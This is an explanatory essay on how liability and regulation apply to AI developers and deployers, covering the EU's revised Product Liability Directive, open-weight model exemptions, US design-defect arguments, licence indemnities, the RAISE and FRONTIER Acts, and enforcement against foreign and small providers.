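The EU's revised Product Liability Directive holds makers liable for defective products, including software and AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe under the directive. The maker also stays responsible for defects that appear later if it controls the software and fails to provide a needed safety update. This gives companies that host their models a financial reason to keep repairing them.

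The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their property or data, unless they use it only for work. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-written fraud has no claim under it, and neither does a job applicant rejected by a biased tool. Victims also have to know which product harmed them, and people who receive a fake invoice usually don't.

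Liability for free open-weight releases is hard to assign under both systems. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model is probably exempt. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service may not be, and courts will have to decide how closely the release must be tied to the service. If a business builds an exempt model into its product, the business is liable for the model's defects and the original developer isn't. The business may be unable to redesign the model, although it could choose a safer one.

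An American court would have to decide what counts as a reasonable alternative design. In a case involving dangerous biology, a victim's lawyers could point to data filtering, which took little extra compute and did little measurable damage to the model in *Deep Ignorance*. In a case involving fraudulent emails, they would struggle, because nobody knows how to remove the ability to write them without damaging the model. They might argue that the developer should have kept the weights on its own servers. The developer would reply that a hosted service is a different product, since its customers wanted a model they could run privately. It could also blame whoever removed the safeguards, and that defence would be stronger if removing them took considerable skill than if the instructions were already online.

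Contracts can move some of the cost back to deployers. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require users to cover the company's losses. This clause can't take away a victim's right to sue Meta, but it lets Meta try to recover from the user what it pays. When the user can afford to pay, this weakens Meta's incentive to redesign the model.

### Does binding a few developers solve the counting problem?

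Regulating large developers instead of deployers mostly solves the inspection problem. A regulator with a small staff could visit 20 companies every month, but 175,000 deployers would overwhelm it. The penalties may still be too small. The RAISE Act's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. If a regulator examines every company each year and has a 50% chance of finding a breach, the expected penalty is at most $500,000, which is less than the annual cost of a modest safety team. That fine isn't the only reason to comply, because later violations carry larger penalties and a large developer also worries about its reputation and about stricter laws.

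The exemption for small developers is deliberate. The original FRONTIER Act tied coverage to heavy spending on research and development so that smaller innovators could avoid unnecessary red tape, according to a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". The exemption is sensible as long as dangerous abilities appear first in the largest companies' models and stay there.

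Dangerous abilities don't stay limited to large developers for long. Distillation and cheaper training let smaller developers reproduce many of them, perhaps without reaching 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue. A hobbyist can also strip the refusals from a downloaded model and share the result without having any revenue. Rules for large developers can still delay the spread of a dangerous ability, especially if they prevent its release, but they don't cover the people who spread it later.

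Foreign developers are a larger gap in American law than in European law, at least on paper. Of the three model families that SentinelLABS found most often on exposed computers, Llama and Gemma2 come from American companies and Qwen2 comes from China's Alibaba. The US government could order Meta not to release a model. It could forbid American websites to distribute a Chinese one, but it couldn't stop the developer from publishing the weights in China. The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on its market. However, the EU may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe, and people can download the weights from a foreign website whether or not the company pays.

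The wording of the nudification ban avoids these gaps by covering providers of every size and nationality. But it brings back much of the problem of having too many providers to inspect. Almost anyone can turn an open image model into an app, so national authorities will have to search for a changing set of small providers, some anonymous and many abroad.
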